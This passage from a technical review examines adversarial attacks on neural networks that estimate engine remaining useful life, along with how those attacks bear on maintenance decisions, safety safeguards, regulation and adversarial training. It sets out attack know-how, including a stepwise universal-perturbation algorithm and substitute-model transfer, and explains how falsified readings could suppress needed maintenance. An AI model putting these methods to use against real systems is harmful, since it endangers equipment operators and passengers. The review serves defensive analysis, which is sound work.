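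In *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attack can continue from one window to the next. Their target was a CNN at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, that helps operators align a crystal that steers stray particles out of the beam. The CNN classifies windows of readings from two radiation monitors while the crystal rotates. They define an attack as a sequence of altered windows, each of which may differ from the previous one only by its newest reading. The sequence ends when the attack cannot find a change to the next reading that keeps the classification wrong, and a sequence of one window counts as spurious.

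On one recorded scan, a single perturbation made the CNN miss the correct crystal position throughout a targeted run of 16 windows. This shows that a consistent attack can keep working across successive windows, but the researchers optimised it over the run with the later readings already known. They also tested only one scan and used a classifier rather than an RUL model.

The CERN study also shows how a test can exaggerate an attack's effectiveness. When the researchers attacked the normalised inputs directly, the attack appeared to fail on only 9.5% of windows. After they checked the altered windows against the real processing steps and the limits on plausible noise, it failed on 76.7%. Part of the gap arose because the system rescales every window by its own mean and standard deviation, so no real signal could have produced many of the altered inputs. RUL studies on C-MAPSS usually take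 fixed scaling limits from the training engines, which avoids that particular error.

### A universal perturbation for engines

An attacker who computes the perturbation before the attack begins does not need future readings. A universal perturbation, an idea from image recognition, is one fixed perturbation that works on most windows. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the original method, which runs an ordinary attack on one image after another and adds up the changes, keeping the total within a fixed size limit.

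Such a perturbation can exist because, in a linear model, the derivatives are the same for every window, so the best perturbation for one window is the best for all. In a neural network the derivatives vary, and a fixed perturbation has less effect when their signs differ between windows. In the linear example with 1,120 readings, derivatives of size 1 and ε = 0.01, a perturbation fitted to each window shifts the estimate by 11.2 cycles. If each derivative instead had its usual sign in only 75% of windows, a fixed perturbation would shift the estimate by an average of 11.2 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 5.6 cycles. Engine data probably suit a fixed perturbation, because a hotter compressor outlet indicates wear in almost any window.

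Basak, Rathore and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning Based Prognostics*, adapted the recipe to RUL models. They attacked the LSTM and GRU that Mode and Hoque had trained on FD001, and they aimed only for overprediction, which they consider far more dangerous than underprediction. Their algorithm builds a perturbation *U* with one value for each of the 80 cycles and 14 sensors:

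1. Set every value in *U* to zero.
2. Add *U* to a window and run the model.
3. If the estimate is more than 10% above the true RUL, count the window as fooled and move to the next one.
4. Otherwise, find the smallest further change along the gradient that lifts the estimate above that mark, and add it to *U*.
5. Clip every value in *U* to between −0.01 and 0.01.
6. After going through all the windows, stop if at least 99% are fooled or if this was the third pass. If not, shuffle the windows and return to step 2.

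Repeated passes help because a change that causes a wrong prediction for one window can undo the effect on another, and clipping can remove part of a change that was needed for an earlier window.

Step 4 of the printed algorithm needs a correction. It follows the gradient of the error, which points towards a higher estimate only when the model already overpredicts. If an engine has 50 cycles left and the model estimates 43, following that gradient lowers the estimate further, so the search has to move in the opposite direction to reach 55. The researchers' code presumably did this, since the attack succeeded on most windows.

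The algorithm uses the true RUL of every window, so the attacker needs run-to-failure records to prepare the attack. The attacker can then carry it out without knowing the true RUL or the engine's current readings.

| Perturbation | Windows fooled, LSTM | Windows fooled, GRU | Mean absolute percentage error, LSTM | Mean absolute percentage error, GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.41% | 20.87% | 14.66% | 13.63% |
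| Made for the LSTM | 86.86% | 81.27% | 48.33% | 44.15% |
| Made for the GRU | 85.05% | 81.50% | 46.69% | 43.88% |

An attack counts as successful if the model overpredicts remaining life by more than 10%. The LSTM already did this on 28.41% of windows before any attack, because its average error is 14.66%. The attack therefore accounts for only about 58 percentage points of the roughly 87% success rate. Of the windows not already above the 10% threshold, the perturbation still pushed at least 82% over it for the LSTM and at least 77% for the GRU.

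As an engine wears out, a smaller overestimate is enough to pass the success test. The estimate must exceed 110 cycles when 100 are left, but only 11 when 10 are left. Basak and colleagues chose a relative test because a small overestimate near the end of an engine's life can be disastrous. The percentage error is also relative, so an error of 5 cycles is 5% with 100 cycles left and 50% with 10 left. The 48.33% therefore cannot be converted into an average number of cycles, and the researchers do not report an RMSE for comparison with other attacks.

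The result is striking because the budget of 0.01 is only about a tenth of the ordinary noise on the compressor outlet sensor. Basak and colleagues tried a range of budgets and found that both measures of error rose with ε. They chose 0.01 because the altered signals still looked the same as the originals.

### Whether the universal perturbation works in a stream

Basak and colleagues present their attack as suitable for real time because the attacker needs no continuous access to the data. The attacker does not need to read the data, but still has to alter the model's input before every prediction because *U* has a separate value for each position in the window. The newest reading receives the last value in *U*. One cycle later, that reading has moved back one position and needs the second-to-last value. A false signal from a sensor cannot change in this way after the system has recorded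 it.

*U* can be added to every successive window only if it is constant over time for each sensor. This reduces its 1,120 free values to 14 fixed offsets of up to 0.01. These would be hard to detect, but they would shift the estimate less than an unconstrained *U* wherever a sensor's derivatives have mixed signs. Basak and colleagues report no test of constant offsets, so their figures apply to an intruder who controls the model's input.

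The restriction loosens if the model does not run at every cycle. In the aircraft system that Mode describes, for example, the model could make one prediction after each 20-cycle transmission. A pattern that repeats every 20 cycles would then line up with every window, and the attacker would have 20 × 14 = 280 values to choose.

Rounding also hinders attacks at the sensor. To show how small the change is, Basak and colleagues plot engine 79's bleed enthalpy, a measure of the energy in air drawn from the compressor. NASA's data give this reading in whole numbers, from 388 to 400 in the training set. An ε of 0.01 changes the reading by 0.12, which is lost in rounding. An attacker who edits the normalised window would not face this limit.

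### Attacking through a substitute model

An attacker still needs a model to compute a universal perturbation. An attacker who cannot copy the target has to use a substitute and rely on the perturbation transferring to the target, which works when both models respond to the readings in similar ways. Two accurate RUL models should respond similarly, at least where wear is obvious.

Basak and colleagues' table shows almost complete transfer between the two models. The perturbation made for the GRU fooled the LSTM on 85.05% of windows, less than two percentage points below the rate for the LSTM's own perturbation. The perturbation made for the LSTM fooled the GRU at a rate only 0.23 points lower than the GRU's own, and it caused a slightly higher percentage error. The 2021 paper devotes a section to transfer, although Kundu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it had not examined the subject.

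Mode and Hoque had tested transfer in 2020 with FGSM and BIM at ε = 0.3, a budget 30 times as large. Kundu and colleagues added the two forms of PGD and the bidirectional LSTM. The table gives the 2023 RMSEs, in cycles, for the same 37 engines.

| Made for | Used against | FGSM | BIM | PGD | PGD with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | LSTM | 18.76 | 29.45 | 38.65 | 40.45 |
| CNN | Bidirectional LSTM | 14.44 | 24.62 | 32.54 | 35.43 |
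| CNN | GRU | 14.23 | 27.12 | 36.76 | 40.11 |
| LSTM | CNN | 18.23 | 31.13 | 40.57 | 44.75 |
| LSTM | Bidirectional LSTM | 14.74 | 21.26 | 37.05 | 39.87 |
| LSTM | GRU | 11.33 | 18.65 | 27.32 | 30.63 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | CNN | 17.44 | 30.67 | 41.53 | 45.66 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | LSTM | 12.32 | 21.36 | 29.43 | 32.65 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | GRU | 10.72 | 19.66 | 25.67 | 28.35 |
| GRU | CNN | 16.22 | 30.45 | 39.85 | 43.83 |
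| GRU | LSTM | 10.89 | 19.52 | 26.54 | 29.52 |
| GRU | Bidirectional LSTM | 9.45 | 17.66 | 23.87 | 25.96 |

Without an attack, the RMSE was 7.92 for the CNN and about 5.8 for the other three networks. Under BIM, the weakest transfer was from the GRU to the bidirectional LSTM, but it still caused 58% of the error increase of a direct attack. Perturbations made for the other networks worked almost as well on the CNN as those made for the CNN itself. The CNN was also the best substitute, because its BIM perturbations raised the error of each other network more than perturbations made for the remaining two did.

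Some transferred attacks did more damage than direct ones. BIM perturbations made for the CNN raised the LSTM's RMSE to 29.45, compared with 26.35 for those made for the LSTM itself. This can happen because BIM does not always find the worst perturbation within its budget. The direct results therefore understate the LSTM's weakness.

### Doubts about the transfer figures

The 2020 and 2023 tables are not independent. Both give the same eight figures for FGSM and BIM perturbations made for the LSTM and GRU and used against the original networks. The four figures for perturbations made for the CNN differ by whole numbers of cycles. In 2020, FGSM and BIM gave 17.76 and 28.45 on the LSTM, and 12.23 and 24.12 on the GRU. The 2023 figures are higher by exactly 1, 1, 2 and 3 cycles. A repeated experiment would be very unlikely to leave every decimal unchanged, so at least one of the tables probably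 contains copying errors.

The networks also take windows of different lengths: 100 cycles for the CNN, 80 for the LSTM and GRU, and 60 for the bidirectional LSTM. A perturbation made for the bidirectional LSTM covers only 60 of the 100 cycles that the CNN receives. Neither paper explains how the researchers made the perturbations fit. If they left the other 40 cycles unaltered, it is surprising that transferred perturbations from PGD with restarts gave a slightly higher RMSE on the CNN than a direct attack, 45.66 against 45.38.

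Neither study tested random noise of the same size, which is a more basic weakness. In the linear example, changing each of 1,120 readings by 0.3 in a random direction typically shifts the estimate by √1,120 × 0.3, or about 10 cycles. Combined with the ordinary RMSE of 5.8, this gives an RMSE of about 11.6, which is higher than four of the six FGSM figures for transfer between recurrent networks. The linear model exaggerates the effect of changes this large, so 11.6 is not a forecast for a real network, but the comparison shows why the experiments needed a noise test.

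BIM provides better evidence because it caused more error than FGSM on every target, even though its changes are smaller overall. Random noise would not cause more error with smaller changes. Basak and colleagues' results are stronger evidence still, because random noise at ε = 0.01 shifts the estimate by only a third of a cycle in the linear example.

### What an attacker without the model still needs

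In these transfer tests, the attacker did not use the target's parameters but had almost everything else. The substitute and the target were trained on data from the same 100 engines, used the same 14 sensors and scaled the readings the same way. Kundu and colleagues state that their black-box attacker has access to the data. Since Basak and colleagues borrowed Mode and Hoque's networks, all three studies largely describe one research group's models trained on one simulated dataset.

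Outside the laboratory, the attacker would have to find out which sensors the model uses, how long its window is and how it scales each reading. If the attacker gets the scaling limits wrong, the physical size of the perturbation changes. The attacker would also need data to train the substitute. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), a report on image classifiers, the substitute can be trained on the target's own training set or on similar data, and the share of adversarial examples that then transfer to the target ranges from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and data. Baronov and colleagues recommend using the same training set and, ideally, a similar network.

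A fairer test would train the target on 50 of the FD001 engines and the substitute on the other 50. None of the three RUL studies did this, so they do not show how well attacks transfer when the attacker has data from different engines.

An attacker who can query the target model can use its outputs in place of some of the missing data. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes training a substitute model on inputs that the attacker submits and the labels that the target returns. With 800 queries, this method made classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google mislabel 96.19% and 88.94% of adversarial inputs. An RUL model returns a number, which carries more information than a label. The attacker could also train the substitute on these estimates instead of true RULs, and so would not need records of engines that failed.

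Collecting the model's estimates could be slow. An engine that produces one estimate per cycle would need 800 cycles to supply 800 of them, more than twice the life of the longest-lived FD001 training engine. An attacker who can see estimates for a fleet of 100 engines would have the same number after eight cycles. An attacker who can submit invented windows directly to the model would need only minutes, but operators of a maintenance system have little reason to give outsiders that access.

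### Two applications from GE

Three further studies describe attacks on real-world applications made in real time or without access to the model. Only one tested attacks on an RUL model, and it used full knowledge of the target.

In *On Adversarial Vulnerability of PHM algorithms*, Yan, Yang and Qiu (2021), who worked at the aircraft engine maker GE, attacked models in two test cases. Both used simulated data, although the paper describes them as real-world applications. One was fault detection in the Tennessee Eastman chemical plant, and the other was RUL prediction on the third part of C-MAPSS. The attack, BIM, used the model's gradients, and black-box attacks were left for future work.

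The fault detector forecasts the plant's next readings and raises an alarm when the real ones differ too much. The area under its ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen faulty sample higher than a randomly chosen normal one. The AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.88 at an ε of 0.00025 and to 0.62 at an ε of 0.035, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

For the RUL model, a CNN with a 35-cycle window, they report the mean squared error. Its square root gives the RMSE in cycles.

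| ε, in standard deviations | Mean squared error | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 242.93 | 15.6 |
| 0.025 | 421.05 | 20.5 |
| 0.045 | 876.89 | 29.6 |
| 0.065 | 1,504.13 | 38.8 |

At ε = 0.025, the squared error rose by 73%, but the RMSE rose by only 32%. The largest budget, 0.065 standard deviations, is more worrying. On the compressor outlet sensor in FD001, it is about 0.03 degrees, roughly the change that Basak and colleagues allowed. The experiment, which used a different kind of network and different engines, therefore supports their finding that very small changes matter.

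It does not support the scenario that Yan and colleagues describe, in which the intruder manipulates signals on the communication channel. BIM needs all 35 cycles before it can compute the first change, but an intruder on a live channel cannot wait for them.

### Choosing when to attack

*INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on streaming data. The attacker keeps only a buffer of recent readings and alters fewer than 10% of time steps. The tests used forecasts of household electricity use, not RUL, and the attacker had access to the model's gradients.

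At each step, a second model produces a range that should contain the next value. If that range is wider than about 90% of recent ones, INTARG alters the input using FGSM, BIM or a momentum method. Otherwise it leaves the input alone. The researchers say the attack selects moments when the model is most confident, but a wide range means the opposite, that the next value is hard to predict.

The main result is that INTARG's RMSE was up to 2.17 times that of a non-selective attack on one dataset and up to 2.42 times on the other. That RMSE includes only the steps INTARG attacked, where forecasts were probably already poor. The paper does not report the error at those steps without an attack, so the ratios do not show how much error the attack added.

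When the researchers tripled the attack budget ε from 0.05 to 0.15 on the first dataset, the non-selective FGSM attack's RMSE doubled, from 0.117 to 0.237, while INTARG's rose by only 17%, from 0.253 to 0.297. This also suggests that much of the error at the selected steps may have been present before the attack.

INTARG also does not clearly solve the problem of overlapping windows. It leaves the input clean at every step it does not select, which suggests that a reading altered for one forecast returns to its true value for the next. Its timing rule would also need to change for an RUL model, because the useful moment to attack is shortly before someone decides on maintenance, whether or not the model is uncertain then.

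### Generating perturbations with a second network

Baronov and colleagues published GENADA in August 2026. Its trained network, the generator, takes in a window *x* and outputs one number per reading, *G*(*x*). During training, the perturbation is

ε × tanh(*G*(*x*))

which keeps every change within the budget. During an attack, the sign function replaces tanh, so every reading moves by the full ε.

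GENADA was tested against three types of classifier on three datasets, each with one sensor and two classes, using budgets of 0.3 to 0.4. None of the tests concerned RUL. The best single-pass generator changed more predictions than an iterative version of FGSM in three of the nine combinations of dataset and classifier. It was faster in use, but its attack was usually weaker.

The GENADA paper presents its method as a black-box attack, although the standard training uses the target's gradients at every step. A second version learns to imitate a stored collection of gradient attacks, which the attacker must first make on the target. The reported transfer tests used generators whose design differed from the target's. An attacker without access to the target would have to train a generator against one classifier and use it on another, which is a different test.

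For an engine, GENADA would need the complete window before it could generate a perturbation, and would generate a new one for each window. An intruder in the edge computer could use it, but already has time to run a gradient attack between flights. For an intruder at the sensor, the perturbations for overlapping windows would conflict, as they do with FGSM.

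## From a wrong estimate to an unsafe maintenance decision

Attack studies report how far the remaining-useful-life estimate moved. The effect on the machine depends on the maintenance decision that follows, and many large errors do not change that decision.

Suppose a model perfectly estimates the RUL of ten engines, two with 22 cycles left and eight with 100. One attack raises the estimates for the two worn engines by 40 cycles, producing an RMSE of 17.9. Another raises the estimates for the eight healthier engines by 40 cycles, producing an RMSE of 35.8. The second attack is twice as severe by RMSE, but a planner would treat an engine with 140 cycles left much like one with 100. The first attack makes two engines close to failure look as if they have 62 cycles left.

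### NASA's asymmetric score

Engineers have known since the early days of C-MAPSS that the direction of an error matters. NASA's *Prognostics Data Challenge* describes a 2008 competition whose penalty grew exponentially with the size of the error and was heavier for late predictions of failure than for early ones. *FedCMAPSS* (2026) gives the formula, which researchers still use. With *d* as the predicted RUL minus the true RUL, the penalty for one engine is

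- e^(*d*/10) − 1 if the estimate is too high or exactly right, and
- e^(−*d*/13) − 1 if it is too low.

The score is the sum of the penalties for all test engines, and a perfect model scores zero. An estimate that is 20 cycles too high adds e² − 1, or about 6.4, to the score, while one that is 20 cycles too low adds about 3.7.

| Size of error (cycles) | Penalty if too high | Penalty if too low | Ratio |
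|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 6.4 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| 40 | 53.6 | 20.7 | 2.6 |
| 60 | 402 | 100 | 4.0 |

*Predictive Maintenance* (2026), a study of combat aircraft engines, gives the usual reason for the asymmetry: overprediction can lead to an in-flight failure, while underprediction only wastes money and part life. If so, penalizing a 20-cycle overprediction only 1.7 times as heavily as a 20-cycle underprediction gives very little extra weight to safety.

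The score changes which models look best. Ramasso and Saxena's *Performance Benchmarking and Analysis of Prognostic Methods for CMAPSS Datasets* lists the top ten entries on the competition's final test set. The tenth had an RMSE of 29.2 cycles, better than the eighth (31.6) and the ninth (32.8). It ranked below them because it overestimated remaining life more often, with late predictions for 65% of engines against 32% for the winner. The winning team capped its estimates to reduce the risk of a late-prediction penalty. The organisers expected such tactics and changed the distribution of remaining lives in the final test set to expose them.

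But the penalty depends only on the size and direction of the error, so overpredicting by 40 cycles adds 53.6 to the score whether the engine has 100 cycles left or 22. In the ten-engine example, the harmless attack scores 429 and the dangerous one 107. The asymmetric score therefore ranks the two attacks in the same wrong order as RMSE, and by a wider margin.

A newer competition, the PHM Society's *PHM North America 2025 Conference Data Challenge*, took remaining life into account. Entrants predicted the cycles left until three maintenance events on commercial jet engines, such as a shop visit for the high-pressure turbine. The scoring code multiplies each squared error by

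- 2 / (1 + 0.01 × true cycles left) if the prediction is late, and
- 1 / (1 + 0.01 × true cycles left) if it is early.

A 40-cycle overprediction then receives 1.6 times as large a penalty with 22 cycles left as with 100. This is an improvement, but a smooth weight cannot represent the point at which a decision changes. The harmless attack on eight engines would still receive more than twice the penalty of the dangerous attack on two.

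### Two thresholds

A simple maintenance rule has two thresholds. *ConfGuard* uses 25 and 60 cycles for C-MAPSS, which gives three possible decisions:

- below 25 cycles, maintain now
- from 25 to 60 cycles, inspect
- above 60 cycles, take no action

The table applies this rule to an accurate estimate and then to the same estimate after an attack.

| True RUL | Shift | Estimate after attack | Correct decision | Decision after attack |
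|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +40 | 140 | No action | No action |
| 22 | +40 | 62 | Maintain now | No action |
| 22 | +20 | 42 | Maintain now | Inspect |
| 100 | −40 | 60 | No action | Inspect |
| 100 | −80 | 20 | No action | Maintain now |

Overpredicting remaining life by 40 cycles is harmless when 100 cycles are left, but suppresses maintenance when 22 are left. With 22 cycles left, overpredicting by 20 downgrades the decision to an inspection, which may still find the wear.

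These thresholds also affect how to interpret some earlier results. With 22 cycles left, an estimate of 24.3 is just high enough to pass the success test that Basak and colleagues used, but it still leads to immediate maintenance. The rate of suppressed maintenance could therefore be much lower than their 87% success rate on the LSTM. The highest-RUL attack in Zhou and colleagues' experiment produced an average error of 45.9 cycles at ε = 0.02. An overprediction that large would suppress maintenance with 22 cycles left, but the figure is an average over engines at every stage of life.

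Suppression is harder still if the model runs every cycle, because a false estimate is followed by a new estimate on the next flight. To prevent both inspection and maintenance, the attacker has to keep the estimate above 60 for the engine's last 60 cycles. This requires a shift of only a cycle or two at first, but almost 60 cycles by the end. A false alarm may need only one bad estimate, because a planner may not cancel a work order when the next estimate looks normal.

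The thresholds must also suit the machine. For an air compressor on the Porto metro, *ConfGuard* uses 2 and 7 days, based on the operator's service agreement. The target there is capped at 14 days, so every estimate would fall below the C-MAPSS threshold of 25 and trigger immediate maintenance, with or without an attack. The measured success rate of every attack would then be zero.

### False alarms in 70% of healthy windows

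Few attack studies examine how their attacks affect maintenance decisions. *ConfGuard*, from November 2026, does so for FD001. The researchers trained three bidirectional LSTMs from different random starting points, using 30-cycle windows with RUL capped at 125, and averaged their outputs. Without an attack, the RMSE was 13.5 cycles. They then computed one universal perturbation, a fixed pattern prepared in advance, and added it to the test data. The 100 test engines supplied 10,196 windows, whereas most studies report results on only the 100 final windows.

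Without a defence, the perturbation shifted the estimates by 65.3 cycles on average and caused false alarms in 70.2% of healthy windows (those with more than 60 cycles left).

The paper gives no number for ε, so readers cannot convert the perturbation into degrees or compare it with sensor noise. A shift of 65 cycles would be alarming at ε = 0.01, the value Basak and colleagues used, but much less surprising at ε = 0.3.

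The decision rule is also unclear. *ConfGuard* adds a margin of 27.9 cycles on either side of each estimate so that the range should contain the true RUL about nine times in ten. As printed, the rule triggers maintenance only when the upper end of the range is below 25 cycles. A worn engine would therefore receive no maintenance order until the model predicted a negative RUL, below −2.9 cycles.

The results appear to come from a more cautious rule that orders maintenance when the lower end of the range falls below 25. One of the paper's own calculations assumes that an attacker must lower an estimate of 125 by about 72 cycles to cause a false alarm, and this matches the lower end. The decisions would then be

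- maintain now if the estimate is below 52.9
- inspect if it is between 52.9 and 87.9
- take no action if it is above 87.9

With this margin, a fall of 65.3 cycles causes a false alarm from any estimate below about 118. Without it, the same fall would cause one only from estimates below about 90. The margin also makes suppression harder. If an engine has an accurate estimate of 22 cycles, an attacker must raise that estimate by 66 for the engine to escape both maintenance and inspection, compared with just over 38 without the margin. A safety margin therefore improves protection against missed failures but increases false alarms, including those caused by attackers.

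The 70.2% figure also depends on the dataset. On FD004, which has six operating conditions and two kinds of fault, a universal perturbation raised the RMSE only from 14.9 to 19.5 cycles and caused false alarms in 4.9% of healthy windows. The researchers attribute the difference to a weak attack. A stronger attack might do more damage, but a high false-alarm rate on the simplest part of C-MAPSS is poor evidence of the rate on a real fleet.

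### Why this attack lowered the estimates

*ConfGuard* cites the universal perturbation that Basak and colleagues made in 2021 as the basis for its own attack. Basak and colleagues aimed only to raise the estimates, and their perturbation did so. *ConfGuard* instead maximised the squared error over a batch of training windows, which rewards an error in either direction.

An attack that maximizes squared error will tend to push estimates in the direction they can move furthest. A network trained on targets capped at 125 cycles never learns to output more than 125, while a healthy engine's estimate can fall by 100 cycles or more. In the usual set of 17,731 training windows from FD001, about 64% have more than 62 cycles left, so they are closer to the cap than to zero. Since the same perturbation is applied to every window, lowering the estimates produces the larger total error.

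The measurements fit this explanation. When the researchers used PGD to compute a separate perturbation for each test window, they raised the estimate by a median of only 8.8 cycles but lowered it by a median of 67.0. Basak and colleagues borrowed different networks. Mode and Hoque had pushed one of their networks, a CNN, to an estimate of 250 cycles, so at least some models trained by that group could overpredict by a wide margin. Zhou and colleagues also found larger errors upwards than downwards. The easier direction therefore depends on the model and its training targets, and an operator would have to test both directions.

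The median of 8.8 cycles may understate the risk of suppression because it covers all windows, most of which come from engines whose estimates are already high. An attacker who recalculated the perturbation for each window could suppress maintenance in 22.1% of windows with fewer than 25 cycles left. This is an upper bound, because the calculation assumes the attacker can choose any estimate the budget allows and alter every overlapping window separately. An attacker who can alter the model's input directly might come close to this rate, but one who falsifies a sensor would not.

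### Pricing the two errors

*ConfGuard* prices a missed failure at $50,000 and needless maintenance at $200. At those prices, an attack that causes false alarms in 70.2% of healthy windows costs an average of $140 per attacked window. An attack that suppresses maintenance in 22.1% of failing windows costs an average of $11,050, almost 80 times as much, although it succeeds less than a third as often.

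Both prices, $200 for needless maintenance and $50,000 for a failure, are assumptions rather than figures from an operator's records. At these prices, maintenance is worthwhile whenever the chance that it would prevent a failure exceeds 0.4% (200 / 50,000). If needless maintenance cost $5,000, the threshold would be 10%, and an attacker would have much more reason to cause false alarms. A price of $200 might suit a small pump, but a shop visit for a large turbofan costs millions of dollars, so neither assumed price fits the engines in the dataset.

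The calculation also treats every suppressed window as a failure, even though an engine passes through about 25 windows in the critical range and a correct decision in any one of them could save it. Because the calculation assigns no cost to inspections, an attacker who forces hundreds of unnecessary ones appears to do no harm. The prices show why equal error rates do not mean equal losses, but the dollar totals are unsuitable for planning a budget.

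### What stands between an estimate and an accident

Kundu and colleagues list engine failure and loss of life among the possible results of delayed maintenance, and Basak and colleagues make the same connection. Neither study models an aircraft's other safeguards, which vary in how much they limit the harm from a wrong estimate.

| Safeguard | What it relies on | How corrupted readings could defeat it |
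|---|---|---|
| Fixed life limit | A count of flights or hours | Only if the intruder also alters the count |
| Scheduled inspection | The physical condition of the part | Only if the operator has cancelled or postponed it because of the estimate |
| Temperature or vibration alarm | Live sensor readings | If the intruder falsifies the readings before they reach the alarm |
| Review by an engineer | Readings, estimates and maintenance history | If the false data form a plausible record |

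Fixed life limits apply to parts such as turbine discs, which can burst through the engine casing if they break. The operator must retire these parts after an approved number of flights, whatever the sensors show. The limits protect strongly against this kind of failure, but they do not cover the gradual loss of compressor efficiency simulated in FD001.

Inspections do not depend on the sensors, because technicians can pass a small camera into the engine and look at the blades. However, a scheduled inspection can easily miss damage that appears late. If inspections take place every 500 cycles and the damage is visible only in the last 60 cycles before failure, the chance that one falls in that period is 60 / 500, or 12%. Predictive maintenance is valuable partly because it can trigger an extra inspection between the scheduled ones, and an attack removes this benefit.

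An alarm may or may not be independent of the data an attacker changes. A worn compressor usually makes the exhaust hotter, and the crew can see the exhaust temperature in the cockpit. Altering records on the ground does not affect that display, but a false signal at the sensor would corrupt both the display and the RUL model's input.

Review by an engineer is more useful against a sudden jump in the estimate than against a false plateau like engine 17's.

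The number of safeguards that share the same data matters most. Suppose three safeguards each miss one dangerous engine in ten. If they fail independently, all three will miss the same dangerous engine once in 1,000 cases. If false readings defeat two of them together, only the third remains, and it misses one in ten. Even if a missed engine then fails, the failure does not usually cause an accident, because twin-engine airliners can continue a take-off and land on one engine.

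### Advice or a replacement for inspection

Operators can use an RUL model to supplement the normal maintenance programme or to replace part of it. When the model is a supplement, an overprediction removes an early warning, but the scheduled work still happens. When the estimate replaces an inspection, an overprediction can remove the last check before failure.

For helicopters, the US Federal Aviation Administration's Advisory Circular 29-2C uses the word "credit" for approval to let a health-monitoring system add to, replace or intervene in accepted maintenance practice. The more serious the failure the system is supposed to prevent, the more evidence the applicant has to provide that the system's hardware, software and data are reliable. The applicant needs less evidence for a system that only gives extra information.

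A 2016 accident shows why regulators are careful. An Airbus EC225 helicopter lost its main rotor near Turøy, Norway, killing all 13 people on board. Norwegian investigators found that a fatigue crack had grown inside a gear in the main gearbox. Neither the vibration monitoring nor the metal-particle detector gave a warning, even though nobody had tampered with the data. An operator who had relied on these readings instead of another check would have had no protection.

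Nuclear plants have traditionally recalibrated their pressure transmitters on a fixed schedule, usually when the reactor is shut down for refuelling. A monitoring system can compare transmitters that measure the same pressure and identify any that have drifted. If the system is only advisory, technicians can use the results to decide which transmitters to check first, and the scheduled calibrations continue. In 2021 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved a method from the company AMS that lets plants skip calibration for transmitters that show no significant drift. These systems detect present drift and do not estimate RUL, but they raise the same safety question, because an intruder who made a drifting transmitter's readings agree with the others could cause the plant to skip a calibration it needed.

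The nuclear approval also covers the case where several transmitters drift together, which comparing them cannot reveal. Plants have to address a "backstop", a maximum interval between calibrations that applies whatever the monitoring shows. An RUL system could use the same safeguard. If an engine must be inspected at least every 200 cycles, a false estimate can delay an inspection by at most 200 cycles.

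### Official requirements on corrupted data

The European Union's information-security rules for aviation, known as Part-IS, require organisations to identify and manage information-security risks that could affect safety. The rules do not mention RUL models, but they cover the integrity and authenticity of data as well as its secrecy, so they apply to falsified engine records that could affect safety. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) helps to administer the rules, which have applied to design and production organisations since October 2025 and to airlines and maintenance organisations since February 2026.

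EASA's certification standard for large aeroplanes, CS-25, has a separate requirement, paragraph 25.1319, to protect the aircraft itself against deliberate, unauthorised electronic interference that could make it less safe. This requirement is relevant to a false device on the aircraft's wiring, while Part-IS is more relevant to a break-in at the ground station.

The EU Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to protect a machine's safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must also collect evidence of interventions in that software. Where the risks call for it, safety-related control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. The regulation covers much factory equipment but not aircraft.

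Whether the readings behind an RUL estimate are safety-critical depends on how the manufacturer uses the estimate. They could be if a machine stops or keeps running based on its estimated RUL, but the manufacturer could argue that they are not if the estimate only appears on a planner's screen. The EU's AI Act explicitly requires protection against adversarial examples where appropriate, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. An advisory maintenance model may well not be classified as high-risk.

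None of these rules sets a maximum shift in an RUL estimate or requires testing with FGSM or PGD. A company can comply by controlling access to the data, without ever measuring how an intruder who gets in could affect its model's estimates.

### Attacks on working systems

There is no known public record of an attack on an RUL model in service, so every success rate in the attack literature comes from an experiment. The lack of recorded attacks is only weak evidence of safety, because an operator who finds a wrong estimate would probably suspect a faulty sensor or a poor model first, and companies rarely publish such problems.

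The closest real precedent is Stuxnet, the malware discovered in 2010 that damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges in Iran. One version recorded normal sensor readings and replayed them while it interfered with the machines, so the plant looked healthy to operators. Stuxnet caused the damage itself, whereas an attack on an RUL model relies on ordinary wear to cause it.

Kundu and colleagues suggest a more dramatic precedent, the two Boeing 737 Max crashes of 2018 and 2019. They cite a post on Lee Neubecker's website that names a cyberattack as a possible cause and proposes that someone used a sonic device against a sensor. The post's title is a question about whether a sonic weapon could have caused the crashes. They give an access date of 22 March 2019, which was 12 days after the second crash and before investigators had published a preliminary report on that crash.

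Investigators did not attribute the false angle-of-attack readings in either crash to a cyberattack, and neither crash involved an RUL estimate. In their October 2019 final report on the first crash, Indonesian investigators found that a repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor. Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault for the false readings in the second crash in their final report of December 2022. The US National Transportation Safety Board disagreed and concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had hit the sensor.

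## Training models to withstand corrupted readings

Ordinary training fits a network to clean windows of sensor readings, so it doesn't limit how far a small change in the readings can shift the estimate. Adversarial training also fits the network to attacked windows, each paired with the correct RUL of the original window. Other defences add random noise, discard and rebuild part of each window, or combine several networks.

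### Training against the worst case

In its full form, adversarial training looks for the network parameters θ that minimise

average over training windows of [ max over perturbations δ within ε of (*f*θ(*x* + δ) − *y*)² ]

The inner maximisation is an attack, which finds the perturbation that causes the largest error on each window. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked windows. For each batch, the training program

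1. runs an attack such as PGD against the network as it currently stands,
2. computes how the error on the attacked windows depends on the parameters, and
3. adjusts the parameters, discards the perturbations and starts again.

The program has to make new perturbations for every batch because the old ones may stop working once the parameters change. If PGD takes ten steps, each training step needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one. Gungor and colleagues give the same formula for their "robust optimisation" attack, but it describes a defence.

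The effect on a linear model is easy to calculate. If *S* is the sum of the sizes of its derivatives, an attacker can always add ε × *S* to the size of the error, so the inner maximum is exactly

(|*f*(*x*) − *y*| + ε*S*)²

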